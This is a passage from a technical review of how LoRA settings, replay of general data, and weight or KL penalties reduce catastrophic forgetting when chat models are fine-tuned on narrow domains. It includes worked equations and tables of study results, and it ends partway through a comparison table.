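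We can't tell from that ratio what would happen if LoRA trained for longer than 300 steps. Forgetting tends to come early, so a longer run might have taught the model more with little extra forgetting, but it might also have left the model as badly damaged as the others. The measured amount of learning also depends on how answers are marked. When the judges required every important detail and no unsupported additions, LoRA gained 16.0 points on SmolLM3's biomedical questions, about half of full fine-tuning's 30.5 rather than about a quarter.

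LoRA did preserve answer formats much better than full fine-tuning. On BIG-Bench Hard, 189 of its 1,620 answers were unreadable, compared with 721 after full fine-tuning and 96 from the initial models. It got 1,041 answers right, compared with 571 after full fine-tuning and 1,154 from the initial models. This benefits someone who needs only a light adjustment and wants the model to keep writing normally.

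Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics until the loss on held-out data began to rise. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more of the original text. They ran each method only once, on a small base model, and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ throughout. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates are about ten times those of full fine-tuning, so the shared rate probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. Still, the result shows that a method that learns less doesn't always forget less.

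### Does a lower rank help?

A lower rank usually means less learning and less forgetting, as in Biderman and colleagues' programming runs, though the effect on forgetting was small in Kalajdzievski's scaling laws. Dettmers and colleagues had found that rank hardly mattered for learning either, but Biderman and colleagues point out that this result depends on $\alpha$. The adapter's output is multiplied by $\alpha/r$, so raising the rank $r$ at a fixed $\alpha$ also shrinks the adapter's contribution. Biderman and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank.

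Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, varied the rank on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters. They trained on a million tokens of mathematics, Czech-English translation and Hausa instructions, with adapters on one feed-forward matrix per layer. They found that an adapter rarely uses all of its rank. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ called a singular value, and a few strong pieces tend to dominate. One measure of how many pieces really contribute is

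$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

For two pieces of strength 1, this measure is 4/2 = 2. For strengths of 1 and 0.1 it is 1.02, so the second piece adds almost nothing. By a related measure, an ordinary adapter of rank 512 had an effective rank of only 265.

Their remedy is a penalty that subtracts $\lambda$ times the logarithm of this quantity from the loss, which favors spreading the adapter's change over more directions. The table gives perplexities, and its last row is for training the same matrices directly.

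| Adapter | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Training mixture | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 | 0 | 6.10 | 13.62 |
| Rank 128 | 0 | 4.61 | 14.20 |
| Rank 256 | 0.1 | 4.56 | 13.98 |
| Rank 512 | 0 | 4.38 | 15.53 |
| Rank 896 (the maximum) | 0 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Rank 896 | 0.1 | 4.53 | 14.65 |
| No adapter | – | 5.64 | 16.56 |

Without the penalty, raising the rank up to 512 improved the fit to the new data but worsened the model's performance on Wikipedia text. A rank-896 adapter can express any change to the matrix, yet it caused more forgetting than training the same weights directly. The parametrisation itself therefore affects forgetting, although the direct training was a single run that fitted the mixture less well. With the penalty, the rank-256 adapter did better than the ordinary rank-128 adapter on both measures.

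A penalty weight of 0.01 also lowered Wikipedia perplexity at every rank from 16 upwards in two 3-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. In a short run of about 500 steps on Hausa, applying the penalty from step 50 protected Wikipedia text best but worsened the fit to Hausa. Starting it at step 400 preserved that fit and still recovered some of the lost performance on Wikipedia text.

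These results complicate the explanation based on new directions. Sawada and Goyal found that directions without a close match in the original matrix held about 96% of the singular-value total in matrices adapted with ordinary LoRA and 97% in those adapted with the penalty, yet the penalised models forgot far less. Limiting the size of the update without any penalty worked almost as well as the smaller penalty weight. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of spreading the change from the effect of keeping it small. They measured perplexity, so it is unclear whether the penalty would preserve the usual length and format of a chat model's answers.

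### Does it matter which layers have adapters?

How much a model learns depends partly on which of its matrices have adapters. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming questions and answers, adapters on the attention matrices alone gave lower scores on HumanEval, a programming test, than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, which process each position in the text separately. Adapting both kinds gave about the same result as adapting the feed-forward matrices alone. The comparison measured only programming, so it doesn't show which choice better preserves what the model already knew.

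Forgetting can still occur when the adapter is restricted to a few matrices. Yao and colleagues adapted one attention matrix per layer, Sawada and Goyal adapted one feed-forward matrix per layer, and both studies found forgetting. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would adapt different sets of layers, train each version to the same new-task score and compare the answers the versions generate.

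### Small steps seem to matter more than few weights

The most encouraging result for a model of about this size comes from Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 types of event, using a rank-32 adapter and one pass through the data. Although each training answer was only a label, five of their settings scored higher than the initial model on every measure, including IFEval, a test of instruction following.

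Four of those five used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and four used an $\alpha$ of 8. A rough measure of step size combines the learning rate $\eta$ with the $\alpha/r$ scaling:

$$\frac{\alpha\,\eta}{r}$$

The learning rate was between 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the five successful settings. In Shi and colleagues' LoRA runs it was 2 × 10⁻⁴, 8 to 16 times higher. The comparison is crude because the runs also differed in rank, data and number of steps, but it is consistent with the damage Yao and colleagues saw at high learning rates. Biderman and colleagues' advice to use the highest stable learning rate suits someone who cares only about the new task.

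The main result looks better than a typical run would, for two reasons. Ashkboos and colleagues picked the five settings because they had preserved the general scores, and one of the three general tests has only 198 questions, so few that the initial model's score on it varied by several points between runs. The task was also easy for the model, which classified 77% of the headlines correctly before fine-tuning and so needed little change.

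Training on step-by-step reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model along with the labels sometimes slightly raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but the model still did worse on the headlines than with label-only training. Splitting the rank between one adapter for the reasoning and another for the labels didn't help, and shortening the reasoning closed only part of the gap.

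## Does replaying general data prevent forgetting?

Lower learning rates and small adapters limit how much fine-tuning changes a model, but the loss is still computed only on the new examples. Replay mixes general data into the fine-tuning set, so training reinforces the model's old behaviour while it learns the new task. This can prevent most forgetting without reducing what the model learns, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the source of the general data.

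### The added loss term

With replay, the training software minimises

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the narrow dataset, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is a loss on the general material, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The gradient becomes $g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{replay}}$, so a small step changes the loss on old material by about

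$$-\eta\,\left(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{replay}}\right)$$

Suppose that, without replay, a training step on the new data makes the model worse at the old material, so that the first product is −3. If the replay text resembles the old material, the second product is positive, say 5, and with $\lambda = 1$ the step makes the model better at that material. The correction is weak at first, because $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero in the initial model, and grows as the damage builds up. If the replay text is unlike anything the model learned before, its gradient may point in an unrelated direction.

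The replay loss $L_{\text{replay}}$ usually takes one of two forms. The first is the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the model to predict the replay text. The second uses the replay text only as context and, at each position, measures the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the initial model and those of the model being fine-tuned. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different.

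### The original training data

The obvious text to replay is the model's own pretraining data. Marek and colleagues could do this with the 205-million-parameter model that they had pretrained themselves. Replaying some of that data with the KL loss led to the least forgetting of the methods they compared, and next-token training was only slightly worse. They also cite Kotha and Liang (2026), who found that replaying pretraining data can reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn the new domain.

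Most developers of open models don't publish their training data, but Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes fine-tuning this model on Welsh, British customs and the use of a computer terminal. The training mixture had about 116,000 examples, of which about 22% were replay examples. About 15,000 of these came from the model's original instruction data, and the initial model wrote the other 10,000 or so, partly by answering chat prompts.

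The finished model scored 94.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 93.6% before, and its IFEval score without step-by-step reasoning rose from 79.9% to 81.0%. Drayson didn't train a 120-billion-parameter version without replay, so the low learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the use of LoRA may partly explain these results.

A trial on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model compared runs with and without replay. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without replay and to 88.2% with it. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. Other settings also changed between runs, but the pattern makes sense because the replay prompts covered chat and instruction following. Replay probably protects mainly the abilities that the replayed material uses.

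### Web text helped in one study and hurt in another

Riemer and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in place of the missing pretraining data. For each fine-tuning example, they added one, three or seven web passages of up to 512 tokens and trained the model to predict each next token in them. The table shows the points lost on their six general tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on the new tasks.

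| Web passages per example | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | Gain, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 2.6 |

Replaying one passage of web text per fine-tuning example removed about 60% of the forgetting in the 7-billion-parameter model without reducing its gain on the new task. This used at most 512,000 tokens of web text per task, about as much as four novels. Three or seven times as much text helped little more, which suggests that the remaining loss is in something web text can't preserve. A likely candidate is the model's behaviour in conversation, since web pages contain no chat template. Adding a weak KL penalty on the fine-tuning examples cut the loss further, from 6.8 points to 3.7, again without reducing the gain.

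Marek and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar idea. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Because Meta hasn't published Llama's pretraining data, the researchers substituted the pretraining text of OLMo 3. Next-token training on this text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay, but using the KL loss on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

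Their explanation is that next-token training forced the model to learn a new body of text as well as the new task. Suppose the initial model gave the next word in a passage a probability of 0.05. Next-token training strongly raises that probability, even though the model hasn't forgotten anything. The KL loss has no effect until the model's probabilities start to differ from the initial model's.

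This leaves open why next-token training on someone else's corpus worked for Riemer and colleagues. One difference is the amount of replay data. According to Shi and colleagues, the Llama experiment used one replay sequence for every four training sequences, or about 50,000 per pass through the data, and weighted the replay loss by 1, 3 or 10. Riemer and colleagues used only 1,000 passages for the setting with the best value, so their models had much less opportunity to learn the web text as a task in its own right.

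The two studies also measured different things. The Llama tests covered science and general knowledge, where narrow fine-tuning may do only modest damage, so the harm from replaying a corpus the model wasn't pretrained on could outweigh the benefit. The Qwen models had lost a quarter of their score on general tests, some of which assessed generated text, so they had more to recover. OpenWebText may also be closer to Qwen's pretraining data than OLMo's text is to Llama's. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Until one does, the KL loss is the safer choice for a corpus that the model's developers didn't use.

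### Text written by the initial model

A language model learns to imitate its training text, so it can generate a substitute for that text. Marek and colleagues first showed this with a 2-million-parameter model that learned four tasks in a row: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When they had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and mixed these into the training data, it forgot nothing. In the 205-million-parameter model, self-generated text prevented forgetting of the pretraining distribution as well as the real text did.

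General text is harder to sample from a downloaded chat model, because the model is trained to respond to a user's message. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the token that marks the start of a text. It generated documents like those in a pretraining corpus, such as a medical trial report, an account of the origins of Cinderella and a Python program. With the KL loss, these samples prevented forgetting as well as the OLMo text did.

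Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying examples that the model had generated, but found that these were not diverse enough to make a meaningful difference. They report this in one sentence, without numbers, so the reason is hard to establish, though the sampling method may have contributed. Favouring the most likely tokens, or starting from a few similar prompts, produces many near-copies of the same text. Marek and colleagues sampled from the unmodified probabilities of their own pretrained models, which gives more varied text.

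### InstructReplay

Shi and colleagues get variety from the prompts instead. They took 9,600 prompts from a public instruction collection, split equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation, and discarded the collection's answers. Before fine-tuning, the initial model answered each prompt once, in its own chat template, with a limit of 512 tokens. They kept all the answers, right or wrong. Between a third and two fifths were cut off at the limit, but the others ended with the model's end token, so they also preserved its tendency to stop.

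Each training step then combined 32 domain examples with 32 saved answers. For a saved answer of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a prompt $x$, the replay loss is

$$L_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

where $p_0$ gives the initial model's probabilities, $p_\theta$ those of the model in training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The software averages this over the saved answers and adds it to the domain loss with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25.

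The gradient of the replay loss with respect to each token's score is $p_k - q_k$, as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that the target $q_k$ is the initial model's probability instead of 1 or 0. Suppose the initial model starts a letter with "Dear" with a probability of 0.6. Before fine-tuning, the difference is zero, so the replay loss doesn't change the score. If training on short factual answers lowers the probability to 0.2, the difference is −0.4 and the replay loss pushes the probability back up.

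With replay, forgetting averaged 2.4 points over the six combinations of model and domain, down from 28.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, while acquisition was about the same (15.5 points compared with 15.2). Two more complete rounds of training gave similar results, with forgetting averaging about 2.6 points over all three. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models fine-tuned with replay gave 72 unreadable answers and 1,143 correct ones, compared with 96 and 1,154 for the initial models. SmolLM3 had cut the letter about voting to eight words after ordinary fine-tuning, but with replay it wrote 195 words, all in lower case as the prompt required.

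Replaying general data did not prevent all forgetting. SmolLM3's score on the programming problems fell from 51.6% to 40.6% in both domains, and its MMLU score fell by 4.6 points after fine-tuning on the engineering data in two of three runs.

### Where replay has to act

To find out which component mattered, Shi and colleagues ran controls that kept the schedule and the weight of 0.25 but changed the replay material or its targets. The table shows averages over the six settings. Length is the median length of IFEval replies relative to the initial model's.

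| What the model replays | Acquisition | Forgetting | IFEval change | IFEval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 | 11% |
| Its own unprompted text, KL loss | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 | 62% |
| The collection's answers, next-token loss | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 | 74% |
| Its own answers, next-token loss | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 | 82% |
| Its own answers, KL loss (InstructReplay) | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 | 85% |

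Acquisition hardly varied, so almost all of the difference lies in forgetting. The unprompted text came from the start token alone, as in the Llama experiment, and the researchers trimmed it to the same number of tokens as the saved answers. Forgetting was still almost four times as great with the unprompted text as with the answers.

A replay loss directly constrains the model only at the positions where it is applied, and affects other positions through the shared weights. Unprompted samples are documents without a chat template, so they constrain the model in situations that users rarely create. Applying the KL loss to the domain answers reduced forgetting even less, leaving 20.6 points, though these short answers contain only about a tenth as many positions. Saved answers to general instructions start after the template token that opens the assistant's turn, so replaying them constrains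 the model where narrow fine-tuning teaches it to be brief.

The size of this effect depends on the model. For SmolLM3 on biomedical data, forgetting was 5.3 points with unprompted text and 4.3 with InstructReplay, a difference that could be chance. For Phi-4-mini on the same data, it was 14.0 points with unprompted text and 1.4 with InstructReplay. Shi and colleagues also used only the sampling method from Marek and colleagues' recipe, with a lower weight and a shorter run, so the comparison doesn't show how well the full recipe would have done.

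Replacing the full probabilities with the saved tokens had little effect, and the "Dear" example shows why. If the saved answer begins with "Dear", the target is 1 and the difference is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If it begins with another word, the target is 0 and the difference is 0.2. The initial model writes "Dear" 60% of the time, so the average difference is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.4, the same as with the KL loss. The individual differences are noisier, however. Marek and colleagues did see an advantage for the KL loss, which they attribute to that noise and their small batches.

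The general tests resemble the replay prompts, since both include instructions, mathematics and code. Shi and colleagues checked that the prompts didn't overlap with the test questions in wording, but they didn't test abilities missing from the replay set, such as refusing harmful requests or working with long documents. Someone who needs the model to keep refusing could add harmful requests to the replay prompts and use the initial model's refusals as the responses. That seems sensible given the results on the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron, but Shi and colleagues didn't try it.

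### Public instruction data

Mixing in a public instruction dataset with its original answers is simpler than having the model write its own answers. In the controls above, mixing in the dataset cut forgetting from 28.1 points to 7.5. But the original answers come from other authors, and training on them moves the model towards their style.

SmolLM3 lost 18.2 points on MMLU after training on this kind of mixture with the engineering data, and 12.3 points with the biomedical data. About half of the collection's academic answers opened with an empty pair of reasoning markers, and the fine-tuned model learned to start its own turn that way with a probability of about 0.3. When the researchers deleted the markers and trained again, the model stopped doing this, but its MMLU score stayed 12 to 21 points below the initial model's. The remaining formatting, the quality of the answers and real changes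 in knowledge are all possible causes of the remaining loss.

In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) compared eight public datasets with one they built to resemble the model's own instruction data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, on a mix of 17% medical questions and 83% general data.

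They reconstructed the instructions by giving the model only the template marker that opens a user's turn and letting it write the user's message. They did this 100,000 times. Marek and colleagues had doubted that chat models could do this reliably, because developers usually leave prompts out of the training loss. Three large models, including the one to be fine-tuned, then wrote three answers each to every instruction and scored all nine. The highest-scoring answer went into the training data.

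| General data in the mixture | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard mathematics | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 46.7 | 81.0 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| Evol-Instruct, the best public dataset | 45.8 | 82.5 | 22.3 | 38.8 |
| GenQA, the worst public dataset | 43.3 | 80.4 | 15.4 | 35.9 |
| Reconstructed instructions, one answer from the initial model | 46.1 | 81.3 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Reconstructed instructions, best of nine answers | 46.7 | 81.9 | 23.3 | 39.2 |

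Scores on the fourth test, of graduate-level science questions, hardly changed. Mathematics scores fell by 1 to 8 points with all eight public datasets, while IFEval scores rose with seven of them. Replaying a general chat dataset can evidently preserve a model's ability to follow instructions while its mathematics declines. Ding and Wang found that a large share of the reconstructed instructions involved coding, mathematics and reasoning, which would explain why replaying them protected mathematics better.

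The evidence for the rest of their method is thin. They didn't fine-tune on the medical data alone, so nobody knows how much forgetting there was to prevent, and there may have been little at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Choosing the best answer from three models raised the average by only 0.4 points. When each instruction had a single answer from the initial model, the reconstructed instructions did no better on average than Evol-Instruct. The method also needs access to other strong models, and it hasn't been tested on a 7-billion-parameter model.

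### When to replay

Most of these studies replay general material throughout the run. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, instead space the replay out, by analogy with people who remember best when they review at growing intervals. Interval $k+1$ follows from the one before it:

$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k\left(1 + \eta_p\, e^{-\rho_p k}\right)$$

where $\eta_p$ sets how fast the intervals grow and $\rho_p$ how soon the growth levels off. With an initial interval of 10 steps, $\eta_p = 1$ and $\rho_p = 0.5$, the intervals are about 10, 16, 22, 27 and 31 steps. The method also lowers the share of replayed examples over time and favours examples that the model seems likeliest to have forgotten, judging by their loss and the time since their last review.

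One study trained models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on MMLU and the two mathematics tests was 52.1% without replay, 52.8% with replay at fixed intervals and 54.5% with the study's full method. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gained similar amounts. In a sequence of eleven tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school science questions was 38.5% without replay, 43.2% with replay at fixed intervals and 56.9% with the full method.

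Lengthening the intervals between replays seems to improve accuracy by itself. Average accuracy was 76.1% with fixed intervals and 78.5% with growing ones. A second comparison of the same schedules in the paper has quite different figures, 84.6% and 89.1%, so only the direction of the effect is dependable.

Lu and colleagues replay stored examples from earlier tasks in a long sequence, but someone who has just downloaded a model has no such examples. Frequent replay at the start fits the evidence that severe forgetting begins early. In a run of a few hundred steps, though, it is simpler to include general data in every batch, and replaying less often would save little computation.

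### What replay costs

Riemer and colleagues estimate that replaying $\rho$ passages per training example multiplies the computation by $\rho + 1$. One passage per example doubles it, and seven make it eight times as large for almost no further benefit.

InstructReplay also doubles the number of sequences, but its saved answers are much longer than the domain answers, so each model processed 3.0 to 3.5 million replay tokens, at least eight times the number of domain tokens. Training on the biomedical data took 1.6 to 2.2 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 cards. Shi and colleagues didn't time ordinary fine-tuning, but their runs on rewritten answers, which like ordinary fine-tuning updated all the weights without replay, took 0.7 to 1.0 hours. Replay made training two to three times as long. If training time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about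 four GPU-hours.

The initial model must also write the answers before fine-tuning. Generating the unprompted samples, a job of similar size, took 1.6 to 2.0 GPU-hours per model. This only has to be done once for each model, because the saved answers can be reused in every later fine-tuning run.

Raising the weight on the replay loss, $\lambda$, from 0.25 to 4 reduced Qwen3-4B's forgetting only from 1.4 points to 1.2, and the model learned a quarter less. With the same change, SmolLM3 learned slightly less and forgot slightly more.

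Replay can also save time. Marek and colleagues used it to train their 6-million-parameter models at a high learning rate, and reached the target loss on Spanish much sooner. They put replay and new sequences into one batch with a single next-token loss, which needs no second model. The KL version of InstructReplay runs the initial model alongside the one in training, which takes about 14 gigabytes more memory at 7 billion parameters. The version that trains on saved tokens avoids this and led to only 0.7 points more forgetting.

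Someone with a single graphics card will probably use an adapter such as LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Riemer and colleagues used LoRA in all their web-text runs, so their results directly support combining LoRA with web text at 7 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues tested InstructReplay only with full fine-tuning, on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

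## Does penalising change from the original model prevent forgetting?

A penalty can work with the narrow dataset alone, whereas replay also needs general text. The penalty is a term added to the loss that grows as the model changes from the original. Some penalties measure the change in the model's weights, and others measure the change in its outputs. In one study, an output penalty prevented almost all forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter model, but similar penalties were much less effective in two other studies.

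### Penalties on the weights

The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its starting value, and the pull grows with the distance. It treats all weights equally, although the model can tolerate large changes in some and almost none in others.

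Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own factor:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The factor $F_i$ is the Fisher information of the weight. It measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's predictions, averaged over old material $x$ and the answers $y$ that the original model would give. If all the factors were 1, EWC would be the squared-distance penalty.

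If a weight feeds directly into the score of the end token and the model stops with probability $p$, the weight's Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. EWC therefore penalises changes to the weight about 250 times more strongly at $p = 0.5$, where a small change has a much larger effect on the model's output.

Both penalties need a copy of the initial weights. EWC also needs a Fisher value for each weight, estimated from the original training data. Someone using a downloaded model would have to substitute general text or the model's own answers for that data.

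Prashant and colleagues tested the squared-distance penalty, with a weight of 0.001, in the same experiments as their FINCH learning-rate schedule. The models learned facts about invented authors. The last five columns show how many points the models gained or lost on general tests.

| Model and training | New facts (%) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | IFEval | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
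| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | 83.5 | −7.3 | −2.0 | −9.4 | −19.6 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, penalty | 83.5 | −5.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 | −14.3 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, no penalty | 83.3 | −10.4 | −0.3 | −21.7 | −3.6 | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, penalty | 82.8 | −10.8 | +0.8 | −11.8 | −3.9 | −6.4 |

The penalty barely reduced learning, and it cut the average loss by 44% in Qwen3-4B and 29% in Llama-3-8B. Most of the benefit was on IFEval. Qwen3-4B's ability to spot which of two answers was invented fell by 1.2 points, compared with 9.8 without the penalty, but its TruthfulQA score still fell by 12.0 points, compared with 13.9. A stronger penalty might have protected more, but Prashant and colleagues tested only one strength.

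The evidence for EWC comes mostly from models that learn a series of tasks. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on T5-Large, a model with about 770 million parameters, after it has learned five text classification tasks in a row. Average accuracy across the five tasks was 28.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 48.7% with EWC and 57.8% with replay. Training on all the tasks together gave 80.0%. EWC therefore reduced forgetting, but much of it remained, and the comparison is weak evidence about the general abilities of a chat model.

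WiSE-FT keeps a model near its initial weights with less computation, by training normally and then averaging the fine-tuned weights with the initial ones. It has given opposite results in two studies. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, found that it reduced the drop in Llama-2-7B's score on general tests from 6.7 points to 0.9. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment, it increased the average drop from 9.6 points to 15.7 in Qwen3-4B and from 9.0 to 20.2 in Llama-3-8B. The way Prashant and colleagues chose settings may explain the increase. Averaging halves the change in the weights, so a search for the best score on the new facts would tend to pick runs that had moved the weights unusually far.

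### Penalties on the outputs

A KL penalty ignores the weights and compares next-token probabilities. For a given text, let $p_0$ be the initial model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ those of the model in training. The divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_k p_{0,k}\,\ln\frac{p_{0,k}}{p_{\theta,k}}$$

adds up a term for every token $k$ on the model's list. Swapping the two models gives a different number. Suppose the initial model gives the end token a probability of 0.9 at the end of an answer, and fine-tuning lowers it to 0.5. With all other tokens treated as one alternative,

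$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51$$

The gap widens when the model gives a high probability to a token that the initial model gave almost none. If the probability of stopping in the middle of a letter rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.64 in the first direction and 1.61 in the second. The second direction therefore penalises new habits more heavily than the first does, and lost habits less heavily.

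KL penalties and EWC are closely related. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, Riemer and colleagues point out that the divergence depends on the Fisher information. With the constant included, in either direction,

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix, of which EWC keeps only the diagonal. The approximation fails for large changes. In the end-token example it gives 0.22, well below both exact values, so EWC can underestimate the damage once the model has moved far.

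A KL penalty, like the replay losses that Shi and colleagues compared, protects the model mainly on the texts used to compute it, because $F$ depends on those texts.

### Strong protection at 7 billion parameters

Riemer and colleagues added $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$ to the loss on the fine-tuning examples and varied the weight $\beta$. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model, with and without the web text described in the previous section. A negative loss in the table means general scores rose.

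| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Points lost, no replay | Gain on new task | Points lost, one web passage per example | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Without replay, a penalty weight of 0.01 removed 94% of the forgetting and kept 85% of the gain. A penalty weight of 0.1 removed all the forgetting, but the model learned less than half as much. The right penalty weight also depends on the model. At 0.1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version kept only 0.3 of its 2.3 points of gain.

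At the weakest setting, the model learned slightly more than it did without a penalty, as did models of the other three sizes. Riemer and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages the model from relying on accidental features of the training prompts, such as particular phrasings. The differences are at most half a point, so it is safer to conclude only that a weak penalty does not reduce learning.

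Combining the weak penalty with replay preserved the full gain and reduced forgetting more than either did alone. The penalty alone left 57% of the forgetting seen with ordinary fine-tuning, and replay alone left 40%. If their effects were independent, about 23% would remain, or 3.9 points, and the measured figure was 3.7. This fits the idea that web text and the penalty protect different behaviour. Using three web passages per example reduced the loss to 2.6 points, with a gain of 2.8. At a penalty weight of 0.01, little forgetting remained for replay to reduce.

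The penalty requires running the initial model on every batch as well, which Riemer and colleagues estimate makes full fine-tuning take 1.5 times as much compute. With LoRA, switching off the adapter recovers the initial model, so the software needs no second copy in memory. It still needs a second pass through the network, because the adapter changes what each later layer receives.

### Weak protection in other experiments

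Shi and colleagues used a KL penalty on domain answers as a control for InstructReplay. The penalty reduced average forgetting only from 28.1 points to 20.6, and acquisition fell from 15.2 to 14.0. The drop in MATH-500 score shrank from 28.0 points to 12.7, but IFEval still fell by 43.3 points, compared with 44.9 without the penalty, and the median IFEval reply was 19% of its original length. The effect also varied by model. On the biomedical data, the penalty raised the combined score $S$ from −10.8 to 9.0 for Phi-4-mini but lowered it from −1.2 to −7.7 for Qwen3-4B.

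The loss itself explains why this penalty can't preserve length well. At each position in a training answer, ordinary training and the penalty pull on the same probabilities. With the direction that Shi and colleagues used, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$, the combined loss is lowest when token $k$ has the probability

$$\frac{q_k + \lambda\,p_{0,k}}{1+\lambda}$$

where $q_k$ is 1 for the token in the training answer and 0 for the rest. Suppose the initial model would stop after one sentence with probability 0.1, and the training answer stops there. With their weight of 0.25, the best value is (1 + 0.025)/1.25 = 0.82. The model still learns to stop after one sentence, only a little less firmly. New facts survive for the same reason, which fits the small drop in acquisition.

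The same reasoning makes Riemer and colleagues' result harder to explain. With their direction of the divergence and a weight of 0.01 or 0.1, the combined loss in this example is lowest at a stopping probability above 0.999, so the penalty should have little effect. Its effect was large, which suggests that their software didn't average the penalty over answer tokens as it does the loss. Some common software settings sum the divergence instead, and over a few hundred tokens this would make a weight of 0.01 act like a weight of several units. Penalty weights from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

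The two set-ups differ in almost every other respect too:

| | Riemer and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
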